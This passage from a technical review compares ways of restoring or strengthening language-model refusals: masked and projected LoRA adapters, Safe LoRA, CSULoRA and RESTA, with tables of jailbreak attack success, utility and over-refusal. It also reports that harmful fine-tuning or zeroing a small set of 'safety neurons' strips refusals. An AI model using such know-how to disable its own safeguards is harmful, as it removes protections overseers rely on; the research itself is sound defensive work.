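ΔW → λ (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

The columns of U are the matrix's top output directions, the columns of V are its top input directions, and λ is a scaling factor. With λ = 1, removing these directions from the adapter made the model less safe, so some of the adapter's effect on safety must have come from directions it shared with the original weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compensated by scaling up the remaining change, trying several values of λ.

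The best of the resulting models beat the ordinary adapter on both safety and reasoning when reasoning was measured with AIME or GPQA. The method did slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the gains modest and inconsistent, and trying several scaling factors gives more chances of a lucky result. If overlap with the original weights were the main cause of the lost reasoning, removing it should have helped more.

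### The dispute over a separate safety subspace

Both groups suggest that safety occupies a small set of directions. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for such a safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the base model's weights from those of the aligned chat model and took the strongest directions of the difference. They did the same with a base model they had trained on safe answers. Then they fine-tuned the aligned and safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and compared the new weight changes with the candidate subspaces.

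These directions do not seem to be specific to safety, because the share of the weight change that fell inside them was about the same for harmful training as for mathematics training, and about the same as for random subspaces of equal size. The directions still mattered for behaviour. Keeping only the part of a change that lay along them preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers.

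Ponkshe and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data, making up 20% of the total, then tried to remove the harm by deleting the weight change along the candidate directions. This reduced mathematical ability along with harmfulness. When they compared the weight changes directly, they found that in the aligned models the change from harmful training overlapped most with the change from mathematics training. In the models they had safety-trained themselves, the mathematics change overlapped most with the safety change. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and has no linear subspace of its own.

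The study's safety-trained models are an imperfect test of refusal because they started from base models that had not yet learned to chat. Training such a model on safe answers teaches it to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, so some overlap with mathematics training is unsurprising. The study also does not cover repairing a damaged reasoning model.

An adapter can work even if the weights have no separate safety subspace. Training only needs to find one small change that restores refusals without disturbing much else, and many such changes may exist. But the results are evidence against the stronger claim that safety and other abilities occupy different parts of the weights, and against any guarantee of protection based on it.

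### New directions can cause forgetting too

Directions unlike any in the original weights can themselves be harmful. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training. Adapters often added strong directions with low cosine similarity to every original direction, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to existing directions, so intruder dimensions almost never appeared among a matrix's ten strongest. Mou and colleagues found much the same geometry but interpreted it as protecting the model's other abilities.

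To test whether the intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, they reduced these intruders to 30% of their strength. Accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%, and forgetting fell by a third. When they instead weakened original directions of similar strength, forgetting increased. So the new directions did interfere with old abilities, despite their low cosines. This is possible because a direction can have a cosine of only 0.017 with each of 3,584 orthogonal directions and still be made up entirely of them.

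This doesn't make adapters worse than full fine-tuning overall. Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics but also forgets less. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that adapters usually forgot less even when both methods learned the new task equally well. The exceptions were adapters trained at high learning rates, which had many intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* found that LoRA limited forgetting most consistently among the adapter methods it compared, although one LoRA setting with a high learning rate forgot the most in its group.

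Studies of training on several tasks in a row disagree about whether low rank preserves earlier abilities. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model for classifying text, on six tasks, merging the adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one. Models trained with adapters of any rank lost earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and those with the lowest ranks lost them fastest, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank alone protected abilities. By contrast, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that average forgetting in BERT, a similar model, was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. However, the LoRA models finished with a lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so they had evidently learned less.

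Mou and colleagues' three rounds of safety patches did little damage, but all three taught the same kind of behaviour. Nobody seems to have counted intruder dimensions after refusal training, or tested whether weakening those dimensions improves reasoning while preserving refusals. Such a test would take little compute because it needs no further training.

### How much of the difference is the learning rate?

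Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full fine-tuning, which probably favoured LoRA. Thinking Machines tried a range of rates for each method and found that the best rate for full fine-tuning was about a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. LoRA's best rate varied little between ranks, although it was somewhat lower at rank 1. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns against the reverse mistake of switching to LoRA and keeping a rate that suited full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports the same tenfold ratio for a model that classifies the safety of prompts, with best rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning.

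If the same ratio holds for refusal training, a learning rate that suited Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters was about ten times too high for full fine-tuning. The exact ratio is uncertain because the best rate for an adapter depends on its starting values and scaling factor. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best rate stays roughly constant as the rank rises in some set-ups and falls in proportion in others.

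These are also the best rates for the new task, but a lower rate may better preserve old abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced performance on the new task by about one percentage point and preserved about nine points on a broad set of earlier abilities. They argue that much of the forgetting that researchers blame on supervised fine-tuning comes from choosing settings only for performance on the new task.

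Liu and colleagues apply the same criticism to LoRA. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over a range of learning rates, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted a Pareto frontier of learning against forgetting. On GPT-2, every LoRA checkpoint could be matched with a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Full fine-tuning also had the better frontier when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics. This held when full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the model's original training.

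Researchers could reproduce the finding by Biderman and colleagues, that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, if they kept only the learning rate at which each method learned the new task best. But full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less if its learning rate is lowered. LoRA's apparent advantage in such comparisons may therefore reflect a more cautious choice of settings.

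Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained models to refuse. Mou and colleagues did, and they used a learning rate ten times higher for the adapter than for full fine-tuning, which matches Thinking Machines' ratio. Full fine-tuning on refusals alone still damaged other abilities far more than the adapter did, so an unsuitable learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole difference. However, they report only one rate for each method, and full fine-tuning also made most of the models safer than the adapter did. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier or lowering its rate further might have preserved more of the models' abilities at the adapter's level of safety.

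## What does masking the adapter add?

A mask limits which neurons an adapter can change. In the published comparisons, masked adapters usually preserve more of a model's other abilities than ordinary adapters, with little or no loss of safety. It is less clear how much this advantage depends on choosing the right neurons, because none of the studies reports how a random mask affects those abilities.

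The main example is SK-Masked LoRA, from *Safety Kernel* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for models that refuse harmful requests in English but often comply in languages such as Bengali. On Qwen3-8B, an ordinary adapter blocked slightly more attacks than the masked one but lowered the model's multilingual mathematics score by about a fifth, while the masked adapter did not lower it at all. The models had not lost their refusals beforehand, so the experiment tests strengthening refusals rather than restoring them.

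### Choosing the neurons

In this study, a neuron is one output of a weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. Xie, Shen and colleagues gave each original model matching sets of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. For every neuron i, they compared its average output on the two kinds of prompt:

Δᵢ = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts)

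scoreᵢ = z(Δᵢ / ρᵢ) + z(Δᵢ)

Here ρᵢ measures how much the neuron's output varies among prompts of the same kind, and z rescales the values so that neurons in different matrices are comparable. Suppose neuron A's average output rises from 0.1 to 0.3 on harmful prompts with a variation of 0.05, and neuron B's rises from 1 to 2 with a variation of 1. Neuron A scores higher on the first term because it separates the prompts more reliably, while neuron B scores higher on the second because its output shifts further. A neuron whose output drops on harmful prompts gets a low score, even if the drop helps to trigger a refusal.

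The researchers took the 5,000 highest-scoring neurons in each language, out of roughly 900,000, and kept only those that appeared in all six lists. This left about 1,000 neurons in Qwen3-8B (0.12%) and 1,400 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.15%), which they call the safety kernel. Six random lists of that length would almost never share a neuron. But the prompts were translations of each other, so a neuron that responds to any mention of weapons could appear in all six lists without contributing to refusal.

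To check that the neurons matter, the researchers set their outputs to zero. Attack success on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, rose from 16.4% to 69.1% in Qwen and from 26.5% to 71.6% in Llama. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons changed attack success by less than three percentage points. The researchers also added the neurons' average outputs during English and Chinese refusals to the model's activity in other languages. Average attack success fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen and from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama. The neurons therefore influence refusals, though a model that depends on so few of them may be easier to sabotage.

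### What the mask does to the adapter

For an input u, SK-Masked LoRA computes

h = Wu + M ⊙ (α/r) B A u,

where M has a 1 for each selected neuron and a 0 for every other neuron. Each row of B affects only one output. If the mask blocks that output, the row has no effect and receives no gradient. Masking the output is therefore the same as keeping a few rows of B and setting the rest to zero:

M ⊙ (B A u) = B_M A u,

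where B_M is B without the blocked rows. If m rows remain, the rank of the weight change can't exceed either m or r.

The reported percentages imply that the researchers analysed the outputs of the gate and up projections. If so, the mask keeps an average of about 15 neurons per matrix in Qwen and 21 in Llama. The neurons are unlikely to be evenly spread, so some matrices probably keep only a few. The table shows the mask's effect on one Qwen3-8B up-projection with 12,288 outputs and 4,096 inputs, assuming a rank-8 adapter.

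| Neurons kept | Adapter parameters in use | Highest possible rank | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 131,072 | 8 | 50,331,648 |
| 15 | 32,888 | 8 | 61,440 |
| 5 | 32,808 | 5 | 20,480 |

With five neurons, the adapter has more parameters than there are weights to change and can produce any change to those weights, so only the mask limits the update. With 15 neurons, the adapter's low rank also limits it.

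The mask also limits how the adapter can affect the rest of the model. The down-projection adds each neuron's value to the layer's output along a fixed direction, so changing 15 neurons can change the output along only 15 directions, all of which the original model already used. An unmasked adapter can change all 12,288 neurons.

Unlike the gate in *CLEAR*, the mask leaves the adapter on for harmless prompts. The selected neurons keep their new weights when the model solves a mathematics problem, so the method works only if changing them does little harm to the model's performance on such tasks.

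### What masking preserved

Xie, Shen and colleagues trained all the adapters with the same settings and the same data, which paired harmful prompts with safe answers in several languages. They compared the six-language mask with an English mask, a union mask and no mask. The English mask has as many neurons as the six-language mask but uses only the English scores. The union mask contains every neuron that made the top 5,000 in at least one of the six languages. The table gives percentages. MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in several languages.

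| Model | Training | Neurons that may change | MultiJail attack success | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 16.40 | 72.6 | 56.0 |
| | Ordinary adapter | 100 | 5.50 | 71.3 | 44.4 |
| | English mask | 0.12 | 8.31 | 72.3 | 45.0 |
| | Union mask | 1.35 | 6.35 | 72.3 | 58.5 |
| | Six-language mask | 0.12 | 7.52 | 72.4 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 26.51 | 67.8 | 47.0 |
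| | Ordinary adapter | 100 | 4.71 | 65.9 | 38.1 |
| | English mask | 0.15 | 6.77 | 67.1 | 43.9 |
| | Union mask | 0.92 | 4.87 | 67.2 | 46.2 |
| | Six-language mask | 0.15 | 5.30 | 67.0 | 46.1 |

On Qwen, the six-language mask scored 13.6 points higher in mathematics than the ordinary adapter, while attack success was two points higher. On Llama, it scored eight points higher in mathematics, and attack success was 0.6 points higher. Most developers would probably accept the increase in attack success on either model for the better mathematics score. The ordinary adapter lowered MMLU scores only slightly, so the mask had less to preserve there.

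The English mask shows that changing few neurons isn't enough by itself. On Qwen, it kept MMLU close to its original level but prevented almost none of the ordinary adapter's loss in mathematics. On Llama, it prevented about two-thirds of the mathematics loss. Both models were also less safe with the English mask than with the six-language mask, even though the two masks have the same number of neurons.

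The union mask was safer than the six-language mask on both models and scored slightly higher in mathematics, so the results don't support the idea that neurons shared by all six languages are special. The union mask also contains every neuron in the English mask, so changing those neurons can't always be harmful. One possible explanation is that neurons chosen in English respond weakly to harmful prompts in Thai or Bengali. An adapter restricted to them would need larger weight changes to produce refusals in those languages, and larger changes could lower mathematics scores more. Measuring the size of the weight changes would test this.

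The study did not measure over-refusal. The training data contained harmful prompts but no harmless ones, so the ordinary adapter's loss in mathematics may come partly from needless refusals, like those of the fully fine-tuned models that often declined to write code. If so, the mask might have preserved the model's willingness to answer more than its mathematical skill.

### Languages that played no part in the mask

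A developer can't collect prompts in every language, so Xie, Shen and colleagues also tested the masked models in Vietnamese, Javanese, German, Japanese and Russian, which they had not used to choose the neurons. Average attack success fell from 14.4% to 9.0% in Qwen and from 18.7% to 4.8% in Llama. Qwen's drop ranged from 2.5 percentage points in Vietnamese to 9.2 in Japanese.

For Llama, this is a reduction of 75%, close to the 80% in the original six languages. For Qwen, the reduction is 38%, compared with 54% in the original six. The safety training clearly carries over to other languages, but the study doesn't give results for the ordinary adapter in these five. An ordinary adapter trained on the same multilingual refusals might have carried over just as well without a mask.

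The choice of the original six languages seems to matter little. Repeating the selection without one of them enlarged the kernel by 8% on average. The largest increase was 18%, from leaving out Bengali.

### Masks in vision-language models

Researchers have applied similar masks to models that accept images. *SafeNexus* (2026) extends the idea to neurons shared by text, images and audio. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) and *One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) both compare a masked adapter with ordinary LoRA.

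Both studies score a neuron by multiplying its average activity by the length of its column in the down-projection, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output. The July study took the top 10% of neurons in each layer for three kinds of prompt: a harmful image with harmless text, harmless text and images together, and harmful text with a harmless image. It removed the neurons that also scored highly on the harmless prompts and kept those that responded to both kinds of harm in English and in at least one other language. The researchers then trained a rank-8 adapter on English safety data only, masking out the rows of B for all other neurons.

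The models were tested in ten languages. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for prompts whose harm is mainly in the image or mainly in the text. MMMU tests college-level questions with images. The last column shows how many of 218 ordinary image questions each model refused.

| Model | Training | Attack success, image | Attack success, text | MMMU | MGSM | Harmless requests refused |
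|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 30.08 | 29.30 | 38.00 | 56.81 | 4 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 8.06 | 6.91 | 38.89 | 46.34 | 19 |
| | Ordinary adapter | 11.39 | 10.66 | 37.67 | 47.89 | 16 |
| | Random mask | 17.74 | 14.53 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| | Chosen mask | 4.92 | 5.63 | 39.78 | 56.00 | 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 30.71 | 19.57 | 50.89 | 67.66 | 15 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 17.66 | 9.26 | 51.22 | 70.17 | 15 |
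| | Ordinary adapter | 14.84 | 8.13 | 50.67 | 69.94 | 16 |
| | Random mask | 19.29 | 12.42 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| | Chosen mask | 10.04 | 6.91 | 51.11 | 72.86 | 14 |

On Gemma, the chosen mask prevented nearly all of the nine-point loss in mathematics that came with the ordinary adapter. It didn't prevent over-refusal, however, as the masked model refused 20 of the harmless requests, compared with four before training and 16 with the ordinary adapter.

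Even full fine-tuning left both of Qwen's utility scores slightly above the original model's, so there was no loss of utility for masking to prevent. Over-refusal also hardly changed. On OKTest, a set of 300 harmless prompts that sound risky, Qwen refused none before training and three or four after each kind of training.

The April study found a similar difference between models. It used harmful prompts in all ten languages for training and considered the top 3% of neurons in each layer. An ordinary adapter lowered LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B's score on MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, from 47.1 to 30.0, and its mathematics score from 59.5 to 48.0. With the masked adapter, the scores were 51.0 and 63.1, both higher than the original model's. On Llama-3.2-11B, the ordinary adapter lowered the MM-Vet score by 8.4 points and the masked one by 1.2, while neither had much effect on mathematics.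 Neither adapter lowered Qwen's scores. The masked Qwen model refused 2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from none, but the study does not report this figure for the ordinary adapter.

In both studies the masked adapter was also safer than the ordinary one, the opposite of the result in *Safety Kernel*. This is surprising, since an ordinary adapter on the same matrices can make every change that a masked one can. The mask must have altered how training went or how well the refusals carried over to new prompts. The July study trained in English and tested mostly in other languages, so a mask of shared neurons may have helped the refusals transfer. The training settings may also have favoured the mask. The study describes them as matched and lists one learning rate for each model, as high as 2.1 × 10⁻³ for Gemma. A rate chosen for the masked adapter could easily be too high for the ordinary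 one, which changes far more neurons.

Both studies report that their method updates about 0.03% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.11% for the ordinary adapter. The 0.03% counts adapter parameters, not the share of weights that change in the finished model. For Qwen, almost all of the counted parameters belong to the matrix A, which the mask leaves intact. The July mask may include up to 10% of the neurons in a layer, and all the incoming weights of those neurons can change.

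### Would a random mask do as well?

If a random mask preserved mathematical ability as well as a mask of safety neurons, developers could skip the search for those neurons. The available studies that trained random neurons don't settle this, because they reported the effect on safety but not on utility.

An adapter masked to random neurons can learn much of the safety behaviour. In the April study, it lowered Qwen's attack success rate to 7.7% on image risks and 7.3% on text risks, nearly as low as the ordinary adapter's 7.2% and 6.9%. Masking to the chosen neurons lowered the rates to 6.2% and 5.5%. The gap was much wider in the July study, where the random mask was less safe than the ordinary adapter on all three models.

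Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, also found a wide gap between training chosen neurons and training random ones. They trained neurons in the attention layers, without an adapter, on harmful prompts in several languages. On MultiJail, training random neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack success from 31.5% to 13.1%, while training the chosen neurons lowered it to 2.2%. For Qwen3-8B, training random neurons made almost no difference (19.9% to 19.5%), while training the chosen neurons lowered attack success to 8.8%. The choice of neurons therefore often matters for safety, but these results don't show whether it matters for mathematics.

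The usual argument that masking the adapter adds something comes from experiments that silence neurons. In the April study, silencing Qwen's safety neurons raised attack success from 31% to 51% on image risks and from 20% to 58% on text risks, while the model kept its mathematics and image skills. The researchers conclude that these neurons are specific to safety, but silencing an equal number of random neurons also left those skills intact, with the same mathematics score of 69.2. The model seems able to do mathematics without most small groups of neurons. A random mask might therefore preserve mathematics too, although retraining a neuron can do more harm than silencing it.

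The April study also includes a mathematical analysis of a single small training step, which helps to explain when a mask should work. Let gₛ be the gradient of the safety loss, gᵤ the gradient of the loss on general tasks, and d the part of gₛ that the mask keeps. With step size η, the general loss changes by at most

η c ‖gᵤ‖ ‖d‖ + ½ β η² ‖d‖²,

where c is the size of the cosine between gᵤ and d, and β measures how quickly the general gradient changes. For small steps the first term dominates, so the mask protects general ability if the remaining safety gradient is nearly at right angles to the general one. The researchers didn't measure this angle in any model.

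A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a random mask keeping a share p of the entries on average multiplies both the safety gain from a small step and the effect on general tasks by p. The trade-off stays the same, as if the developer had used a lower learning rate. A chosen mask improves the trade-off only if, for the same safety gain, its neurons conflict less with general tasks than the average neuron does.

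The same reasoning suggests a second missing control, an ordinary adapter trained with a lower learning rate or for less time. In *Safety Kernel*, the ordinary adapter on Qwen was safer than the masked one, so a fair comparison would stop training it when attack success fell to the masked adapter's level, about 7.5%, and then test its mathematics. At that point it might have lost much less than 11.6 points.

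Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much the training recipe matters. Their ordinary adapter, of rank 64 on all the weight matrices, raised Qwen3-8B's MGSM score slightly, from 55.1% to 56.2%, but lowered its MMLU score from 85.0% to 78.4%. In *Safety Kernel*, the ordinary adapter mainly damaged mathematics and left MMLU almost intact. Zhang and colleagues' adapter also barely changed attack success on MultiJail, so the model lost knowledge for little gain in safety there. Training only the chosen neurons kept MMLU at 84.1%. Some of their adapter figures are doubtful, however, because they report exactly the same two attack success rates for the adapters on Gemma and Llama, although the models started from very different levels.

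Comparisons between the neuron methods are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report average attack success of 0.29% and 3.41% for their method on two tests with Llama. *Safety Kernel* lists the same method at 1.11% and 4.41%, and its own method at 1.20% and 4.35%. The older method would be better on both tests if the original figures were used. Fei Shen is an author of all four papers, so results from an unrelated group would add more than another study like these.

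### Starting from selected singular vectors

An adapter can also be narrowed by choosing directions in the weights instead of neurons. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, did this in four steps:

1. They split each weight matrix into its singular pieces, each with an output direction uᵢ.
2. They recorded the matrix's outputs while the model gave safe answers to harmful prompts, and found the 128 main directions of those outputs. They did the same for ordinary instructions.
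3. They gave each piece the score ‖Uₛᵀuᵢ‖² − ‖Uᵤᵀuᵢ‖², where the columns of Uₛ and Uᵤ are the main directions for safety and for ordinary use. A score near 1 means that uᵢ lies almost entirely within the safety directions and outside the ordinary ones. A direction that matters equally for both scores zero.
4. They started the adapter from the highest-scoring pieces, usually 128 per matrix, in the form ΔW = U diag(σ) Vᵀ with every strength in σ set to zero.

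The strengths σ start at zero, so the first training step can change only them, which keeps the update within the chosen pieces. After that, U and V can change too, and the adapter may drift towards other directions. A mask on neurons blocks this drift completely. The number of trainable parameters also stays almost the same as in an ordinary adapter.

Gu and colleagues applied adapter masking to three existing methods for making Llama-3-8B-Instruct resist jailbreaks. ReFAT trains the model to refuse even when the internal signal for refusal has been removed. CAT trains it to resist small harmful changes to its internal representation of the prompt. CB (circuit breakers) pushes the model's internal states on harmful prompts away from their original values. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 harmless prompts from XSTest.

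The table averages attack success over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. An attack counted as successful if any of ten sampled answers complied. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and the XSTest column gives the share of 100 other harmless prompts that the model answered.

| Training | Adapter | Attack success | MT-Bench | IFEval | GSM8K | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
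| None | – | 21.1% | 7.91 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 98% |
| ReFAT | Ordinary | 12.3% | 7.59 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 98% |
| | Selected vectors | 9.7% | 7.96 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 98% |
| CAT | Ordinary | 19.1% | 5.21 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 70% |
| | Selected vectors | 10.2% | 7.58 | 64.9 | 73.7 | 93% |
| CB | Ordinary | 2.6% | 7.92 | 76.0 | 75.7 | 84% |
| | Selected vectors | 2.5% | 7.92 | 77.6 | 75.7 | 96% |

The selected vectors helped most with CAT, where the ordinary adapter had done serious damage. They restored nearly all of the lost mathematical ability and made the model safer, but it still followed instructions worse than before. With CB, the ordinary adapter had left general ability intact, and the main gain was a drop in refusals of harmless prompts from 16% to 4%. This is better evidence on over-refusal than the neuron studies provide, but all the models were trained on prompts from the same test, which may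 have made them look less cautious than they would elsewhere.

The method also helped ReFAT on two other models. Attack success against Mistral-7B fell from 44.4% to 38.6%, and the model answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 73%. Attack success against Gemma-2-2B fell from 21.9% to 18.7%, with no change on XSTest.

Gu and colleagues also ran the control that the neuron studies lack. They started the adapter from random singular vectors and measured utility. The next table shows the average of the four utility scores, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten.

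| Training | Ordinary adapter | Random vectors | Selected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | 80.5 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| CAT | 56.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

For CAT, random vectors produced almost all of the improvement, so the benefit came mainly from the adapter's new form or its starting values. For ReFAT, the gain was much smaller, and most of it came from selecting the vectors. Selection seems to have helped safety more. Attack success was 9.7% with selected vectors and 10.6% with random ones for ReFAT, and 10.2% and 15.8% for CAT. The CAT comparison is doubtful, because the paper reports identical results on every attack for random vectors and for the vectors with the largest singular values.

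## Can the update that did the damage be corrected afterwards?

The update can be corrected afterwards, often without further training, but the correction tends to remove some of what the model learned from its task. The task update is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and those of the aligned model that fine-tuning started from. Deleting all of it would restore every refusal but also remove everything learned from the task, so several methods try to delete or shrink only the harmful part. At best, attack success returns to its original level and the model keeps nearly all of its gain on the task. Later tests by other groups have found weaker results for the older methods.

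### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, introduced a method that many later studies use as a baseline. It treats each adapted weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. For Meta's Llama models, these can be the published base and chat versions.
2. Build the projection C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which keeps only the part of an update that lies in output directions that alignment changed.
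3. Compute the cosine between the adapter's change ΔW and its projection CΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

Take an invented layer with two outputs, where alignment changed only the first.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Task learning | 1 | 2 |
| Damage to refusals | 0 | 1 |
| Whole update | 1 | 3 |
| After projection | 1 | 0 |

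The cosine between the update and its projection is 1/√10, or about 0.32. This is below the threshold of 0.35, so the method replaces the update with its projection. That removes the damage, but also most of the task learning, because both were in the second output.

The test can also miss damage. An update of (−1, 0) directly reverses what alignment did, but it equals its own projection, so its cosine is 1 and the method keeps it.

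Hsu and colleagues mostly used a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. It also rescales each direction, so it isn't a true projection. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that the scaling factors add up to ‖V‖. If the norm were 10 in a matrix with 4,096 outputs, the average direction would keep about 0.24% of its update. Replacing an adapter in this way may therefore come close to deleting it. The exact formula, by contrast, changes nothing if V is square and invertible, because C is then the identity matrix. Both versions restored safety in the experiments, so perhaps V was not invertible or rounding errors affected the result.

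In one of the original results, projecting the update looks much like deleting it. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 95.8% of harmful requests. When Hsu and colleagues projected every adapted matrix, compliance fell to 3.0%, the same as before training. The conversation score was 6.34, against 6.31 for the original model. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave almost the same result after projection. Neither case had a useful task to preserve, so discarding the update would have worked as well.

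In a second experiment, the researchers trained the model on a useful task, summarising conversations, with 1,000 ordinary examples and the same 100 harmful ones. Attack success rose to 45.5%, and projecting about 11% of the adapted matrices lowered it to 8.8%. The summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the 34% before training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to project about 35% of the adapted matrices. This lowered attack success from 20.6% to 10.3%, with almost no loss in summarising.

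Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) later re-examined the method, taking capability into account.

### Shrinking the suspect parts

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weight difference V but shrinks parts of the adapter instead of deleting them. The aligned directions are V's strongest input and output directions, enough to cover 95% of its squared strength. The method splits ΔW into four blocks: one within the aligned directions on both the input and output sides, two within them on one side only, and one outside them on both.

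The corrected update X should stay close to ΔW while having little in the last three blocks. It minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²,

where the sum covers those three blocks. The blocks are orthogonal, so each has its own solution. Setting the derivative to zero gives

X_b = ΔW_b / (1 + λ_b), with λ_b = E_b / (E₀ + 0.05E).

Here E_b is the squared size of the block, E₀ that of the fully aligned block and E that of the whole update. The method leaves the fully aligned block unchanged. If that block holds 5% of the squared size, the two one-sided blocks 20% each and the outside block 55%, then the one-sided blocks shrink to 33% of their original values and the outside block to 15%. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

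This rule shrinks larger blocks more without measuring harm, so it would barely change a small harmful update outside the aligned directions.

The researchers compared their method with Safe LoRA and with RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) proposed in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* RESTA leaves the update in place and adds a safety vector to the damaged weights:

W_repaired = W_damaged + γ(W_aligned − W_unaligned),

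usually with γ = 0.5. The difference between a base model and its chat version contains helpfulness as well as safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore made their own unaligned model by training the chat model on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. In their 2024 tests on Llama-2-7B, RESTA lowered the share of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training on ordinary tasks, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning.

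For the newer comparison, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 harmful examples. The table gives percentages. IFEval measures how well a model follows detailed instructions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, measures general ability.

| Model | Version | Attack success | IFEval | ARC-Challenge |
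|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 2.69 | 73.57 | 72.01 |
| | After LoRA training | 60.58 | 82.96 | 73.38 |
| | Safe LoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 | 73.38 |
| | RESTA | 5.19 | 66.47 | 71.16 |
| | CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 73.29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Original | 2.50 | 76.50 | 77.13 |
| | After LoRA training | 48.85 | 84.42 | 76.11 |
| | Safe LoRA | 4.04 | 85.06 | 77.13 |
| | RESTA | 6.54 | 63.57 | 68.26 |
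| | CSULoRA | 1.35 | 85.78 | 77.30 |

CSULoRA made Llama slightly safer than the original model and kept 60% of the gain in instruction following. Safe LoRA didn't lower attack success. RESTA did, but it left the model worse at following instructions than before any fine-tuning, so it must have damaged older abilities too.

The ranking changes on Gemma. Safe LoRA removed nearly all of the damage there and kept the whole gain, and CSULoRA was only a little better. Both Safe LoRA runs used a threshold of 0.5, and the researchers found that 0.35 left nearly every matrix unchanged. A fixed threshold evidently doesn't carry over well between models.

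CSULoRA's results are promising, but the evidence is limited. The researchers used one random seed and checked answers against a list of refusal phrases, so a harmful answer that contained such a phrase would count as safe. They didn't measure over-refusal. They also didn't compare the method with the simplest alternative, multiplying the whole adapter by a constant such as one half, so it is hard to say how much the choice of directions contributes.

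### Choosing weight by weight

A projection affects every weight in a matrix, including those that matter most to the task, whereas a mask can be more selective. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a mask learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers. Each weight in the update gets a probability of being kept, and only these probabilities are trained. DPO, the preference-training method that Mou and colleagues also used, adjusts them until the masked model favours the safe answers. Where the mask is zero, the weight returns to its value in the aligned model.

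The experiments used LoRA on a 7B model and full fine-tuning on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). For each harmful question, GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the repaired model's answer with the base model's, and a higher harmlessness score means that it preferred the repaired model's answer more often. The scores are averaged over models trained on five different tasks. The last column gives results for two versions of the mask, one limited to values of zero and one and another that also allows values in between.

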